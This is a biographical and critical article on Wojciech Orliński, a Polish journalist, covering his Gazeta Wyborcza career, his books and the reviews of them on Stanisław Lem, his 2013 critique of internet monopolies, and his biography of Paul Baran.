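# Wojciech Orliński: Polish journalist, science-fiction critic and biographer of Stanisław Lem

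## From chemistry to Gazeta Wyborcza: education, journalism, blog and union work

Wojciech Orliński (born in Warsaw on 24 January 1969) is a Polish journalist, blogger and author. He trained as a chemist, wrote a regular column for the daily Gazeta Wyborcza from 1997 to 2021, and has taught chemistry since 2020. He is also one of Poland's best-known popular writers on Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), who wrote the novel *Solaris* and *Summa Technologiae*, a book-length essay on where technology might lead.

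Readers outside Poland are most likely to come across Orliński through Lem. Two of his stories appeared in English, in the anthologies *Lemistry* (2011) and *Conradology* (2017), and Litro Magazine's author profile, *Wojciech Orliński*, calls him "a recognised authority on 'Lemology'".

### Chemistry and the Polish left

Orliński took his degree in chemistry at the University of Warsaw. The science-fiction monthly Nowa Fantastyka published one of his stories in November 1991, when he was 22. In the 1990s he was an activist in the Polish Socialist Party, a small group that carried on the name of pre-war Poland's main socialist party. He also helped found a magazine, Lewą Nogą ("With the Left Foot"), according to Conrad Festival's *Wojciech Orliński*, a 2017 guest profile from the Kraków literary festival. The magazine's name is a pun on a Polish expression for being in a bad mood, getting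 up with one's left foot.

In 1999, two years after Orliński joined Gazeta Wyborcza, Książka i Wiedza published his Polish translation of Isaiah Berlin's *Karl Marx: His Life and Environment*. The book is an intellectual biography by a liberal critic of Marxism, so the translation is weak evidence of what Orliński thought of Marx. It does show that he still found Marx worth reading ten years after communist rule ended in Poland.

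### The Gazeta Wyborcza years

Gazeta Wyborcza ("Electoral Gazette") began in 1989 as the newspaper of the Solidarity opposition, in time for the elections that brought down the communist government. The paper and the Solidarity trade union soon fell out. On 5 September 1990 the union's national commission withdrew the paper's right to print the Solidarity logo on its front page. *Jak odebrano logo „S” Gazecie Wyborczej?* (2025) ("How did Gazeta Wyborcza lose the 'S' logo?"), from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance (IPN), revisits the episode. The front page of Gazeta Wyborcza (2026) for 24 February still carries the old slogan, "There is no freedom without Solidarity", and lists a print run of 35,000 and 317,000 digital subscriptions. Agora, the media company that published the paper during Orliński's time there, also published several of his books.

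His early work there included interviews. Two from 1998 are *Absolwent* ("The Graduate") and *Alchemik* ("The Alchemist"), which ran thirty issues apart. His usual territory became popular culture and what Conrad Festival calls "socio-political issues related to new media". That is a broad remit, and three later pieces from Duży Format, the paper's magazine supplement, give an idea of how broad:

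- *Futurama nie działa* ("Futurama Isn't Working"), from 17 April 2014, is a four-page travel piece from Detroit. Futurama was General Motors' exhibit at the 1939 New York World's Fair, a model of a future built around the car. Detroit had filed for bankruptcy nine months before the article came out, so the title is presumably a joke about that future.
- *Kaczyński kontra Chrobry, czyli O aferze "Libération"* ("Kaczyński versus Chrobry, or On the *Libération* Affair"), from 3 January 2022, is a column whose title sets Jarosław Kaczyński, then Poland's dominant politician, against the country's first king.
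- *Hejtuję influencerów, lofciam deinfluencerów*, from 13 February 2023, is a column about social media. The title is in Polish internet slang, half of it borrowed from English, and comes out roughly as "I hate on influencers, I luv deinfluencers". Deinfluencers are people who go online to talk their followers out of buying things.

Some of his books deal with the same subjects. In 2007 he wrote a preface and a chapter on Polish urban legends for the Polish edition of Mark Barber's *Urban Legends*. *Ameryka nie istnieje* ("America Doesn't Exist", 2010), one of his three travel books, describes a journey across the United States. *10 lat emocji. Kino polskie 2005–2015* ("Ten Years of Emotions: Polish Cinema 2005–2015", 2015) covers a decade of Polish film.

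### The blog and the newsletter

Orliński started his blog, Ekskursje w dyskursie ("Excursions in Discourse"; the Polish title rhymes), in August 2006. He had been at the paper for nine years, and his first book, on Lem, came out the following year. The blog now has its own web address.

He also writes an English-language newsletter, Eastsplaining, on Substack. The name reverses "westsplaining", a word eastern Europeans use for Westerners explaining eastern Europe to the people who live there. The newsletter is the most direct way for people who do not read Polish to read his own writing, since almost all of his journalism and most of his books are in Polish.

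### President of the union at Agora

From 2011 to 2021 Orliński was president of the Solidarity trade union at Agora, part of the same Solidarity that had taken its logo away from Gazeta Wyborcza in 1990. By 2011 Solidarity was an ordinary trade union with branches in individual companies, whose heads represent members in dealings with management. The job matters most when a company wants to cut staff, because Polish law requires employers to consult their unions before collective redundancies.

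In January 2026, well after Orliński's presidency, Agora announced plans to cut up to 166 jobs at its newspapers, websites and radio operations, at a cost of about 11.7 million złoty, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland’s leading media group announces large-scale redundancies* (2026). Gazeta Wyborcza was among the titles affected.

The presidency put Orliński in an unusual position, because for ten years he both wrote a column for Agora's best-known newspaper and represented its unionised staff. Agora also published three of his books in that time, the film book and two about the internet. When he later wrote about media and technology companies, he had both written for a media company and dealt with its management. None of this proves a conflict of interest.

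### Leaving the paper and teaching chemistry

The usual dates for Orliński's move from journalism to teaching are 2020, when he began teaching chemistry, and 2021, when his regular column and union presidency ended. On those dates, he taught for at least some months while he still had his column and union post.

The 2021 date needs a qualification, because his byline still appeared in the paper after that. His column on Kaczyński came out in the first days of 2022, so he could have written it before the new year, but the one on influencers came out in February 2023, too late to have been left over from 2021. Agora also published his biography of Copernicus, *Kopernik. Rewolucje* ("Copernicus: Revolutions"), in 2022. He most likely gave up a permanent place at the paper in 2021 and went on contributing from outside. His union presidency ended the same year, which fits this explanation but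 doesn't prove it.

Litro Magazine and Aspen Institute CE's *Wojciech Orliński* both describe him as a regular columnist for Gazeta Wyborcza since 1997 and give no end date, but neither is good evidence that he stayed. The Litro profile mentions only his 2007 Lem book, so it probably dates from when the description was true. The Aspen note mentions his biography of Lem, so it dates from 2017 at the earliest, but it could easily have been written before 2021.

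## Science-fiction critic and Lem scholar: the books from 2007 to 2017 and their reception

Orliński wrote science fiction before he became known for writing about it. His story "Retro" came out in 1991, and Nowa Fantastyka later printed "Śnieżka" ("Snow White", 1999), "Wszystkie szajby świata" ("All the World's Manias", 2007) and "Socpunk" (2008). "Diabeł warszawski" ("The Warsaw Devil") appeared in a horror anthology in 2007. Including the two stories that later came out in English, he published only seven in 26 years.

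His best-known story is probably "Stanlemian" (2011). Its characters gamble in virtual reality, and one of them hires the protagonist to get his money into the real world without his girlfriend finding out. The title is a reply to "phildickian", a word for stories in the manner of the American writer Philip K. Dick, where nobody can tell what is real. In a "stanlemian" situation, somebody has already solved that problem. The English version was one of six stories from *Lemistry* shortlisted for a 2012 science-fiction translation award.

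The story came out in Polish in *Głos Lema* ("Lem's Voice"), an anthology for the 90th anniversary of Lem's birth. In his introduction, the novelist Jacek Dukaj complained that everybody in Poland knows Lem, but the generation raised on the *Witcher* fantasy books doesn't really read him. Orliński faces the same problem in his popular books on Lem.

His novel, *Polska nie istnieje* ("Poland Doesn't Exist", 2015), is an alternate history that branches off in the summer of 1877, when American railway workers went on strike against wage cuts. Troops and militias helped to break the real strike within weeks, but in the novel it sets off a socialist revolution that changes politics all over the world. The hero travels through Europe to the United States in an early 21st century without Poland. In 1877 Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary held Poland's territory, and the country came back only in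 1918, after all three empires had collapsed. The title presumably refers to the idea that Poland might never have returned if the decades before 1918 had gone differently.

The title also matches *Ameryka nie istnieje*, his American travel book. In *Lem. Una vida que no es de este mundo* (2021), the Spanish edition of his Lem biography, Orliński writes that he loves visiting places that don't exist. As a journalist, he made a small speciality of looking for roads that have vanished from the map and towns that a novelist or film-maker invented.

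### Reading Lem through communist Poland

As a critic, Orliński looks first at how people lived in the time and place a story was written. He calls himself an offspring of the Polish People's Republic (PRL), the communist state that lasted until 1989, and he thinks this helps him understand Lem, who wrote most of his work there. Lem had to apply for a washing machine and fight for spare parts like everybody else. Orliński argues that we won't understand the stories about Pirx, Lem's unheroic space pilot, without knowing this background. His main example is "Ananke", in which a ship crashes while landing on Mars and Pirx joins the commission that investigates. Orliński reads it as a typical investigation from a socialist country, moved to another planet. In *His Master's Voice*, a novel about scientists working on a government project, he similarly sees the uneasy dealings between the communist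 authorities and intellectuals.

*Stanisław Lem, Holocaust Survivor* (Wołk, 2018), a review essay in *Science Fiction Studies*, mentions a case where this approach works very well. Under the socialist economy, writers often had to collect royalties from foreign publishers in person and spend them in the country that paid them. Lem explained to Dick that he would have to come to Poland for his earnings from the 1975 Polish edition of *Ubik*, and Dick could not understand this. Dick also wrote to the FBI that "LEM" was the code name of a committee of communist agents. Knowing how the royalty system worked helps explain one part of the misunderstanding.

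Still, "we won't understand" is too strong. Lem had many readers in West Germany and the United States who had never queued for a washing machine. Orliński's approach is good at explaining where details in the stories came from, but less good at explaining why people who don't know those origins enjoy the stories anyway.

### *Co to są sepulki?* (2007)

Orliński's first book on Lem is a lexicon, *Co to są sepulki? Wszystko o Lemie* ("What Are Sepulki? Everything About Lem"), which the Kraków publisher Znak released in March 2007. It has 284 pages, with drawings by Lem and illustrations by Daniel Mróz, the artist most Polish readers associate with Lem.

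The title comes from one of Lem's comic stories. Ijon Tichy, a space traveller, looks up *sepulka* in a cosmic encyclopaedia. The entry refers him to *sepulkaria*, places for sepuling. Under *sepuling* he finds only that it is an activity, with a reference back to *sepulka*. So he flies to the planet, where sepulki are advertised everywhere but nobody will talk about them. When he tries to buy one, the shop assistant asks where his wife is, and is speechless when Tichy says he isn't married.

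Orliński covers all this on pages 191 to 193, including a later novel in which Tichy learns that the encyclopaedia was a hoax. On page 245 he reports that when Russian readers asked Lem in 2005 what sepulki were, Lem answered that he had no idea himself. The question is a good title for a lexicon because it comes from a reference book that doesn't answer it.

Culture.pl (2007), a Polish cultural website, printed part of the foreword along with the publisher's announcement. Orliński hoped to infect new readers with his fascination and to have something left over for people "already addicted". For the addicts he offered, among other things:

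- the Hungarian for *awruk*, a word of Lem's that is a common Polish obscenity when read backwards
- a record of which stories came and went in successive editions of *The Star Diaries*
- the novel in which Lem put a portrait of Janusz Wilhelmi, a powerful communist official
- the reason why Lem's mad scientists are all so alike.

He returned to the scientists ten years later in the biography, where, Wołk notes, he names Mieczysław Choynowski as the model for many of them. Choynowski ran a seminar on the philosophy of science in Kraków after the war, and Lem attended it as a medical student.

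An interactive iPad version, *Lemologia, czyli co to są sepulki?* ("Lemology, or What Are Sepulki?"), followed in 2012. Readers rarely read a lexicon from beginning to end, so the format suits a tablet.

### The 2017 biography

Orliński's *Lem. Życie nie z tej ziemi* ("Lem: A Life Out of This World") was published by Czarne and Agora on 2 August 2017. Krakow UNESCO City of Literature's announcement, *The premiere of Stanisław Lem’s biography is coming!*, billed it as "the first Polish biography" of Lem, though two had already appeared in Russian, in 2014 and 2015. Agora's newspaper, Gazeta Wyborcza, printed an extract on the day of publication, titled *Czego nie wiesz o Lemie* (2017) ("What You Don't Know About Lem").

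Each of the book's nine chapters takes its title from a work by Lem. Orliński chose the titles to fit Lem's life, so they don't follow the order in which Lem wrote the works.

| Chapter | What it covers |
|---|---|
| *Wysoki Zamek* (*Highcastle*) | Childhood in Lviv, at that time the Polish city of Lwów |
| *Wśród umarłych* ("Among the Dead") | The Soviet, German and second Soviet occupations of the city |
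| *Wejście na orbitę* ("Entering Orbit") | Kraków, medical studies, the first science-fiction novel, marriage |
| *Dialogi* (*Dialogues*) | The mid-1950s, early film projects and the sepulki story |
| *Eden* | Growing fame and the move to Kliny, outside Kraków |
| *Niezwyciężony* (*The Invincible*) | The troublesome house, friendships, tours of the Soviet Union |
| *Głos Pana* (*His Master's Voice*) | *Summa Technologiae* and the 1960s, up to the birth of Lem's son in 1968 |
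| *Katar* (*The Chain of Chance*) | The 1970s, illness, more trouble with films and with Dick |
| *Pokój na Ziemi* (*Peace on Earth*) | The Solidarity period, years abroad and the last novel, *Fiasco* |

The prologue is set in Kliny in the early 1960s, at four in the morning, when snow has blocked the only road. Lem creeps down to the basement to light the boiler. First he eats two bars of German marzipan that he has hidden from his wife, who wants him to lose weight, and throws the wrappers behind a cupboard. He breaks up the frozen coke with a metal-clad pole, pours on too much fuel and causes a small explosion. Then he goes upstairs to write. He is still annoyed about an argument the day before with his friend, the literary critic Jan Błoński, who would not admit that computer networks matter more than Proust. He decides to give the quarrel to Trurl and Klapaucius, the two robot inventors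 in *The Cyberiad*.

At this point Orliński says it is time for the all-knowing narrator to take off his mask. He built the scene from real elements but has no idea whether such a morning ever happened. He can't prove that the pole inspired a similar one in *The Star Diaries*, or that Błoński had anything to do with the robots. Builders did find a pile of sweet wrappers from the 1960s and 1970s behind the cupboard, but nobody ever caught Lem eating there. He thinks too many biographers write as if they knew everything. The only story he can honestly tell is his own, about a present-day journalist trying to piece together a life from the material he has. He will write it "as I know it, and not as it was".

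The warning is fair, but the reader remembers the scene better than the warning. Orliński returns to the scene in the first chapter, where he quotes Lem's description of a confectioner's window in pre-war Lwów, full of marzipan figures, and says he can't rule out that Lem typed it with the taste of a secret bar still in his mouth. He hedges the sentence properly, but he is still using a scene he made up to help explain a real book.

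The Latin title of the prologue means "I have done what I could", and the epilogue completes the proverb with "let those who can do better". In the epilogue, Orliński describes meeting Lem and disagreeing with Lem's journalism.

### An aunt without a name

For Lem's childhood, Orliński compares *Highcastle*, Lem's 1966 memoir, with the book-length interviews that Stanisław Bereś and Tomasz Fiałkowski later did with him. He also draws on conversations with Lem's son Tomasz and on Tomasz's memoir. The difficulty, Orliński writes, is that Lem's memories are like an atom, which is mostly empty space. The closer a person was to Lem, the less there is about them. Lem gives his schoolteachers full names and sometimes a page of description, but his schoolmates only a first name and an initial. Most relatives are just "uncles and aunts", and he never names his parents.

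One of these relatives is "the aunt from Jagiellońska Street". In *Highcastle* she has a fierce turkey outside her house and a parlour that the boy isn't allowed to enter. He sneaks in and bites into a marzipan fruit that has gone as hard as stone. More than thirty years later Lem told Fiałkowski that she was called Berta and was the mother of Marian Hemar, a popular songwriter who had emigrated to England. Orliński concludes that Lem could not have named her in the 1960s, because the censors would have cut any mention of Hemar or stopped the whole book.

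This is convincing, but censorship over Hemar doesn't explain why the parents have no names. Orliński explains that using research by Agnieszka Gajewska, a literary scholar at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań. Her 2016 book *Zagłada i gwiazdy* ("The Holocaust and the Stars") is his source for the marriage of Samuel Lem and Sabina Wollner on 30 May 1919. The name Samuel alone would have pointed to Lem's Jewish origins, which he avoided discussing all his life. Orliński adds that the parents declared their Polish identity by choosing "Stanisław", an unmistakably Polish name.

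Orliński's reading of Lem's first name may well be right, but Wołk shows that it is incomplete. Lem's second name was the Germanic Herman, and according to Gajewska his father was active in the Jewish community. She also found school certificates with very good marks for Judaism classes, although Lem later claimed to know nothing about the religion.

He also went to Lviv with a 1914 guidebook, expecting to find nothing. The city had changed so little that he began to believe Lem's passage about the confectioner's window, which he had doubted since he was a boy. His change of mind is understandable, although the old buildings don't prove what was once in the window.

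Orliński's account of the Lem family's move to Kraków is better supported. Older sources gave the date as 1946, but he dates it to the summer of 1945. He also worked out why the Lems got off there when the trains went on to Silesia. Karol Kołodziej, a family friend from Lviv, had moved to Kraków early in the war and had a flat ready for them.

### Gajewska's research and the pogrom of 1941

Gajewska and Orliński worked at nearly the same time and showed each other parts of their manuscripts. Wołk credits Gajewska with making the important discoveries first. Orliński also wrote the screenplay for *Autor Solaris* ("The Author of *Solaris*", 2016), a television documentary about Lem.

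The pogrom of summer 1941 is central to both books. After the Germans entered Lviv, they and Ukrainian nationalists forced Jews to carry decomposing bodies out of the Brygidki prison and murdered many of them. Lem carried corpses for hours and survived because the Germans stopped the pogrom once a camera crew had finished filming. In *His Master's Voice* he gave the experience to a character, Doctor Rappaport. Gajewska and Orliński also find traces of it in the heaps of bodies in *Eden* and the dead crew in *The Invincible*.

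Gajewska takes this much further than Orliński. Kobielska, in *Kryptonimy i echa. Proza Lema jako tekst pamięci* ("Cryptonyms and Echoes: Lem's Prose as a Memory Text"), follows her in discussing Lem's fiction as disguised testimony. Orliński reads the fiction this way more sparingly. He suggests, for instance, that Lem refused to reprint *Among the Dead*, an early novel about the occupation, because he had revealed too much of himself in it. Lem said he refused because the book was worthless. Wołk finds some of Gajewska's readings far-fetched, which lends some support to Orliński's caution.

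### What the reviewers thought

Wołk complains that Orliński puts too much of himself in the book. He calls it "a sort of gonzo biography", after the style of journalism in which the reporter becomes a main character. Orliński keeps returning to his own childhood, shows off what he knows about cars, and brings in his mother, a retired doctor, as an expert on Lem's illnesses. Even so, Wołk thinks the two books complement each other perfectly.

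Aleksander Długołęcki, who reviewed the biography in 2020, saw it as a story about Lem as a person that tries to trace his fiction to events in his life, rather than as a classic biography. His main criticisms were that Orliński hardly uses archival files, depending on memoirs, letters, literary works and earlier studies; that he lacks a strong feel for Lem's period and so can't place Lem properly in history; and that the endnotes and awkward bibliography make the book hard to read. Długołęcki nevertheless credited Orliński with handling a huge amount of information, and he thought the chapter on the occupation conveyed powerfully what Lem went through. He concluded that the book was important and attractive.

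The criticism about the period is the weakest of these. Długołęcki gives no example, and his own summary of the chapters is full of period detail, such as the party secretary whose protection helped a Kraków publisher get *Dialogi* past the censors. Wołk, by contrast, finds that Orliński meticulously reconstructs the historical background of the war years.

Orliński was open about being a journalist working with the material available to him, but more was available, and some of the limits of his sources came from where he chose to look. In Polish and Ukrainian archives, Gajewska found the school certificates, evidence that Lem had spent time in the ghetto (which he had denied), and the code name of a secret-police operation against him, "Astronaut".

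### Gajewska's own biography

In 2021 Gajewska published *Stanisław Lem. Wypędzony z Wysokiego Zamku* ("Stanisław Lem: Expelled from Highcastle"), a full biography of 712 pages. Majewski (2022), in *Z kosmosu na Ziemię… i z powrotem* ("From Space to Earth… and Back"), calls it the world's first full and reliable biography of Lem. He describes Orliński's book as its "prototype", brilliant but selective.

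His reasons are mostly about sources. Gajewska quotes hundreds of passages from unpublished letters, including a friendly correspondence with the American writer Ursula Le Guin, who offered to help Lem settle in the United States. She also went back to stories from the 1940s that no one had reprinted in a book. Majewski is particularly impressed that Lem's mother finally appears as a person. From Lem's memoirs, Orliński could tell only that she existed.

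Majewski doesn't think the newer book is better in every way. He finds it so factual that it gets a little boring, and he can't see why readers need to know how long the biblical Naphtali lived. He objects to the way Gajewska scolds Lem for wanting a comfortable life. She also has Lem wishing the "newly elected" prime minister Tadeusz Mazowiecki well in May 1991, four months after Mazowiecki left office. Majewski is also uneasy about the direction of Lem studies. Within fifteen years, he writes, the Jewish theme has gone from absent to dominating the field, and critics are close to treating everything Lem wrote as masked autobiography. That warning applies to Orliński too, though less strongly, since most of his book is about Lem's life after the war.

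Someone reading about Lem for the first time will probably still find Orliński's book easier to enjoy, but Gajewska's is better for checking facts about the family or the war.

### *Lem w PRL-u* (2021)

Orliński's next book on Lem partly answers the criticism about documents. Wydawnictwo Literackie published *Lem w PRL-u* ("Lem in the Polish People's Republic") for the centenary of Lem's birth. It is a large selection of his letters from Tomasz Lem's private archive, with Orliński's introductions on grey paper and the letters on white. Bukowski (2022), in *Osobliwość lemowych kalk* ("The Peculiarity of Lem's Carbon Copies"), reports that only about a fifth of the text is by Orliński. In an interview Orliński gave this as the reason it was his best book so far. Bukowski finds the remark immodest, but it sounds more like a joke at Orliński's own expense.

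The letters survive because Lem told the screenwriter Aleksander Ścibor-Rylski in 1955 that he would start typing with carbon paper and keeping copies, and did so. Orliński calls what followed the "Carbon Paper Era". He arranges the letters in four chapters, on film adaptations, publishing, cars, and a mixture of politics and everyday complaints. Lem sends film companies careful outlines, which they discard, until he breaks with the whole industry in 1978. He asks officials for permission to spend his own money on a car. He complains about power cuts, a dead telephone and a local shop that refused to sell him halva. The halva letter makes the marzipan more believable, though it doesn't prove anything about the basement.

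The letters also support Orliński's view that everyday life in the PRL matters for reading Lem. He wonders how many more masterpieces Lem could have written without these fights with institutions. Bukowski replies that the absurdities also gave Lem ideas, and Orliński's own reading of "Ananke" supports this point.

Bukowski's main doubts are about the editing. Orliński shortened some letters to save space and assures readers that the meaning is unchanged, but he doesn't explain how he decided what to cut. In the publishing chapter he also tried to leave out remarks that could damage someone's good name, since Lem could be merciless about other writers. Orliński was uncomfortable acting as a censor, especially in the chapter with the most censorship. Leaving the remarks out may have been decent, but it makes Lem look kinder to his colleagues than he was. Anyone studying what he thought of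 other Polish writers will need the original letters.

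## From Lem's warnings to the internet, technology companies and AI

Orliński first met Lem in 1996. In the epilogue of the 2017 biography, he describes their meetings and admits that he adored Lem's fiction but disagreed with his journalism. From 1992 Lem wrote columns for the Catholic weekly Tygodnik Powszechny and the monthly Odra, where he complained constantly that Poles were wasting the freedom they had miraculously regained. Orliński writes that Lem liked nothing in politics, technology or the economy.

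In *Lem at Amazon*, an interview on Lem's official website, Orliński also told Lem it was amazing how rarely anyone analysed the humour in his books. Lem answered that some topics, such as genetics, were unsuitable for serious treatment. He had drawn the weird skeletons in *The Star Diaries* to make the subject less horrible.

While nearly everybody else was delighted with the internet, Lem warned readers of the Polish edition of PC Magazine about its consequences. He considered himself a realist. He told Orliński that he had nothing against progress, but thought people used it "mainly to do disgusting things".

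Lem's PC Magazine essays came out as the book *Bomba megabitowa* ("The Megabit Bomb"). According to Borowski's *Po wybuchu bomby megabitowej II. Nowe czasy* ("After the Explosion of the Megabit Bomb II: New Times"), Lem worried about internet users' illusion that they could communicate faster and better online, or even swap their identity for a more suitable one and move into a computer game, where life seemed to have no problems. He thought it was worse when serious scientists saw the new technology as a chance to create artificial life and artificial intelligence. He also knew that the race for discoveries had become a struggle for power.

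Lem seems to have known much of the internet secondhand. From the mid-1990s he dictated his articles to his son or his secretary, and he joked in an interview that he had no missile shield but did have an anti-internet filter, his secretary.

Like Orliński, Czapliński had doubts about Lem's late journalism. In *Stanisław Lem*, he found the pessimism of the last books, including *Bomba megabitowa*, sometimes predictable and not very convincing, and asked how an enthusiast for inventions had become a prophet of catastrophe.

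Orliński wrote in the epilogue that Lem had been alone in the world in his predictions about the internet. This is too generous, since the American critic Neil Postman had published *Technopoly* in 1992, and the astronomer Clifford Stoll attacked the excitement about the internet in *Silicon Snake Oil* in 1995.

Lem may have changed Orliński's mind, but Orliński doesn't credit him with this in any known text. Orliński published his own warning about the internet in 2013, four years before the epilogue, so he may instead have reached his views by himself and then gone back to Lem's with more sympathy.

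### *Internet. Czas się bać* (2013)

That warning was *Internet. Czas się bać* ("Internet: Time to Be Afraid"), a 286-page book published by Agora. The fullest discussion is a review by Szpunar (2015), in *Prawdowatość Internetu i pęknięta bańka informacyjna* ("The Truthiness of the Internet and the Burst Information Bubble"). Orliński says the book isn't a scholarly work, but Szpunar finds that he footnotes his facts as carefully as a scholar would. Orliński thinks people rarely criticise the internet because they are afraid of seeming backward.

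The first eight chapters, whose titles all begin "How we lost…", cover the loss of freedom of choice, rights, access to information, privacy, free speech, work, culture and transparency. The ninth is about how to get them all back.

Much of Orliński's argument is about who controls the internet. He describes Google, Amazon, eBay, Apple and Facebook as near-monopolies that want control over people's lives, sometimes break the law to get it, and make money from material other people created. He writes that the internet was supposed to be "a network without a centre", made up of equal nodes, and that nobody foresaw how centralised it would become.

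Orliński's explanation is that people use Facebook because everybody else is there, not for lack of a better service. Somebody who moves to a better one alone will find none of their friends on it, and every new user makes Facebook a little more useful to the others and a little harder to leave. Economists call this a network effect, and it can keep a company on top for years without the best product.

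Joining costs nothing, but Orliński doesn't accept that the services are free. Either advertising funds them, or users give something in return without seeing it, most obviously personal data, which helps companies target advertisements. Szpunar contrasts this with NSFNET, an American research network and early backbone of the internet, whose rules forbade commercial use.

Advertising also affects what people find when they search. Orliński argues that Google treats information as a raw material, to extract and process with industrial efficiency. In his view, the company aims to show people as many links as possible and get them to click as often as it can. A false page that attracts a click is worth as much as a true one, so it doesn't matter whether the information is true or only *prawdowata*, "truthy". The word comes from "truthiness", which the American comedian Stephen Colbert coined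 in 2005 for things that feel true although nobody has checked them.

Poles have for years shared a remark attributed to Lem, that he hadn't known there were so many idiots in the world until he looked at the internet. It sounds so much like him that few people think of checking it. Krowoderska.pl's *Stanisław Lem przewidział, co internet zrobi z ludzkim mózgiem* ("Stanisław Lem Predicted What the Internet Would Do to the Human Brain") points out that nobody seems to have found where he said it, and that he probably never did.

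Orliński's argument works better for quotations and political gossip than for train times. Someone who misses a train because of a bad search result will notice, and may try another search engine. Google therefore has some commercial reason to give accurate results, but only where users can easily find out that a result was wrong.

The book also introduced many Polish readers to the filter bubble, the American writer Eli Pariser's name for the personalised selection of information that online services show each user. Pariser counted 57 signals that Google used to decide what to show, including a person's location, browser and earlier searches. Each user is alone in the bubble, usually doesn't know that it exists and never chose to enter it. Orliński calls this the fulfilment of the censors' eternal dream, because the audience doesn't know it is being censored.

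His example is the crash of a Polish government Tupolev near Smolensk in 2010, which killed President Lech Kaczyński and 95 other people. Supporters of Law and Justice, the party led by the president's brother, would see evidence of explosives on board, while supporters of the governing Civic Platform would see evidence for the official account that the crash was an accident.

Orliński thinks it is very hard to get out of the bubble, and Szpunar suggests it may be impossible. Her own footnote makes this doubtful, because she says that anyone who deletes their cookies becomes a new person to Google. Deleting them wouldn't hide a user's location or browser, but it would help. The Smolensk example is also weak because Poles who disagreed about the crash bought different newspapers too, and they would have gone on disagreeing if Google had shown everyone the same links. A search engine may make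 the division worse, but the example can't show by how much.

Orliński also attacks the idea that the internet makes people active. He relies on the "1% rule", a rough estimate that 1% of users create material, 9% edit it or pass it on, and the other 90% only look. Szpunar agrees, and adds that internet users are often the same people who sit on the sofa in front of the television.

### Apple, the state and the newspapers

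Szpunar likes the book but objects, among other things, that Orliński defends Apple while criticising Google and Amazon. One possible reason is that Apple earns most of its money from selling devices, so it has less need to collect data for advertisers. But Apple also decides which apps to allow in its shop, and a book that begins with lost freedom of choice should criticise that. Her objection gained support in 2023, when the European Commission put Apple on its first list of "gatekeepers", companies that must follow special competition rules, together with Amazon and the owners of Google and Facebook.

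She also thinks Orliński treats internet companies as almost the only threat to people's freedom and money, and forgets about states. Her example is the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. Edward Snowden began to reveal the extent of its surveillance in June 2013, the year the book came out, so Orliński may have had little time to deal with it. Even so, the omission weakens his argument about privacy, because a government can demand or take the data a company has collected on millions of people, which makes the two threats difficult to separate.

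The objection about newspapers is more awkward for Orliński. He contrasts the monopolised internet with a traditional press that isn't censored, which Szpunar finds debatable. He wrote for a newspaper whose publisher competed with Google for advertising and also published the book. Editors leave things out every day, sometimes for bad reasons. The best defence of Orliński is that newspaper readers know roughly whose choices they are getting and all get the same front page, so they can argue about what an editor left out much more easily than about search results nobody else has seen.

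Despite the title, Szpunar concludes that Orliński is a balanced sceptic, not a technophobe. He only touches on many of the dangers, and she finds his portrayal of the companies slightly caricatured at times, but she thinks the disputable claims make the book more valuable. "Sceptic" seems right, but "balanced" is harder to reconcile with her own complaints about Apple, the state and the press.

Later events have supported his complaint about monopoly more than his claims about truth. In August 2024 an American federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. The court examined how Google kept competitors out, not whether the company's search results were true.

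Orliński's explanation of Facebook also makes the question in his ninth chapter hard to answer. If people stay because everybody else does, telling individual readers to leave won't achieve much. Large groups would have to move together, or the law would have to let people on different services talk to each other, as customers of different telephone companies can.

### Paul Baran and the network without a centre

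Six years later Orliński wrote about the internet's origins in *Człowiek, który wynalazł internet* ("The Man Who Invented the Internet", Agora, 2019), a biography of the engineer Paul Baran. Baran was born in 1926 in Grodno, then in Poland and now in Belarus, and his family moved to the United States in 1928. According to Lemelson-MIT's *Paul Baran*, he spent much of his childhood helping in the family grocery store in Philadelphia. After earning a degree in electrical engineering, he became a technician at the company that built UNIVAC, an early commercial computer.

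Baran did his important work on networks at the RAND Corporation, a think-tank that advised the American military. He was looking for a way to keep communications working after a nuclear attack. In a centralised network, messages pass through a few switching centres, so an enemy can cut everybody off by destroying them. According to EBSCO's *Paul Baran*, he instead proposed a distributed network, which could keep working after losing some of its parts.

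It works roughly like this:

- Each node has links to several neighbours, and no single node is essential.
- The sender's equipment cuts a message into small blocks and puts an address on each one.
- A node passes each block to a neighbour along whatever route is working, so blocks from the same message can travel by different routes.
- The equipment at the other end puts the blocks back in order.

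If an attack destroys some nodes, the others send the blocks around the gap. Engineers now call this method packet switching. *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors, Hackers*, an essay on how people write about the internet's past, quotes a popular history in which the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling described the network as designed "to transcend its own unreliability".

Orliński's title gives Baran too much credit. The British scientist Donald Davies also devised packet switching, and Ohio State University's *Where Wizards Stay Up Late*, a page on a history of the internet's beginnings, names both men. The same page explains that ARPANET, the American research network that grew into the internet, was built mainly to let researchers share computers, not to survive a nuclear war. Lemelson-MIT says people have called Baran one of the "grandfathers of the Internet", which is a fairer description.

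According to the retailer zakupywgodzine.pl's description of *Biografia Paula Barana* ("Biography of Paul Baran"), Baran convinced American generals to invest in his idea. The Air Force was interested, but nobody built the network as Baran had planned it. The first ARPANET connection, made in California in 1969, belonged to a different project. The sales text is weak evidence of what Orliński argues in the book, and any exaggeration in the title may be the publisher's as much as his.

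Baran's design helps explain Orliński's 2013 complaint. It protects a network against the loss of cables and switching centres, but it doesn't stop everybody from sending their blocks to the same company. A message on Facebook can take any route that works, yet it has to pass through Facebook's computers before a friend can read it. The internet can therefore be centralised as a business even though its engineering is distributed.

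The claim that "nobody foresaw" the centralisation is still a little strong, because telephone companies had known since the early 20th century that people want to join the network their friends are on. Lem agreed completely when an interviewer suggested that uncontrolled rubbish was replacing the valuable material on the web. Orliński's complaint is nearly the opposite, that a few companies control too much. They can both be right, since nobody checks most of what people post, and a handful of companies decide which posts other people see. But this difference complicates the view that Orliński is simply carrying on Lem's warnings.

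Lem was already uneasy about artificial intelligence in the 1990s. Orliński's own view of it is unclear, because no text by him about chatbots, AI in schools or AI companies has been found.
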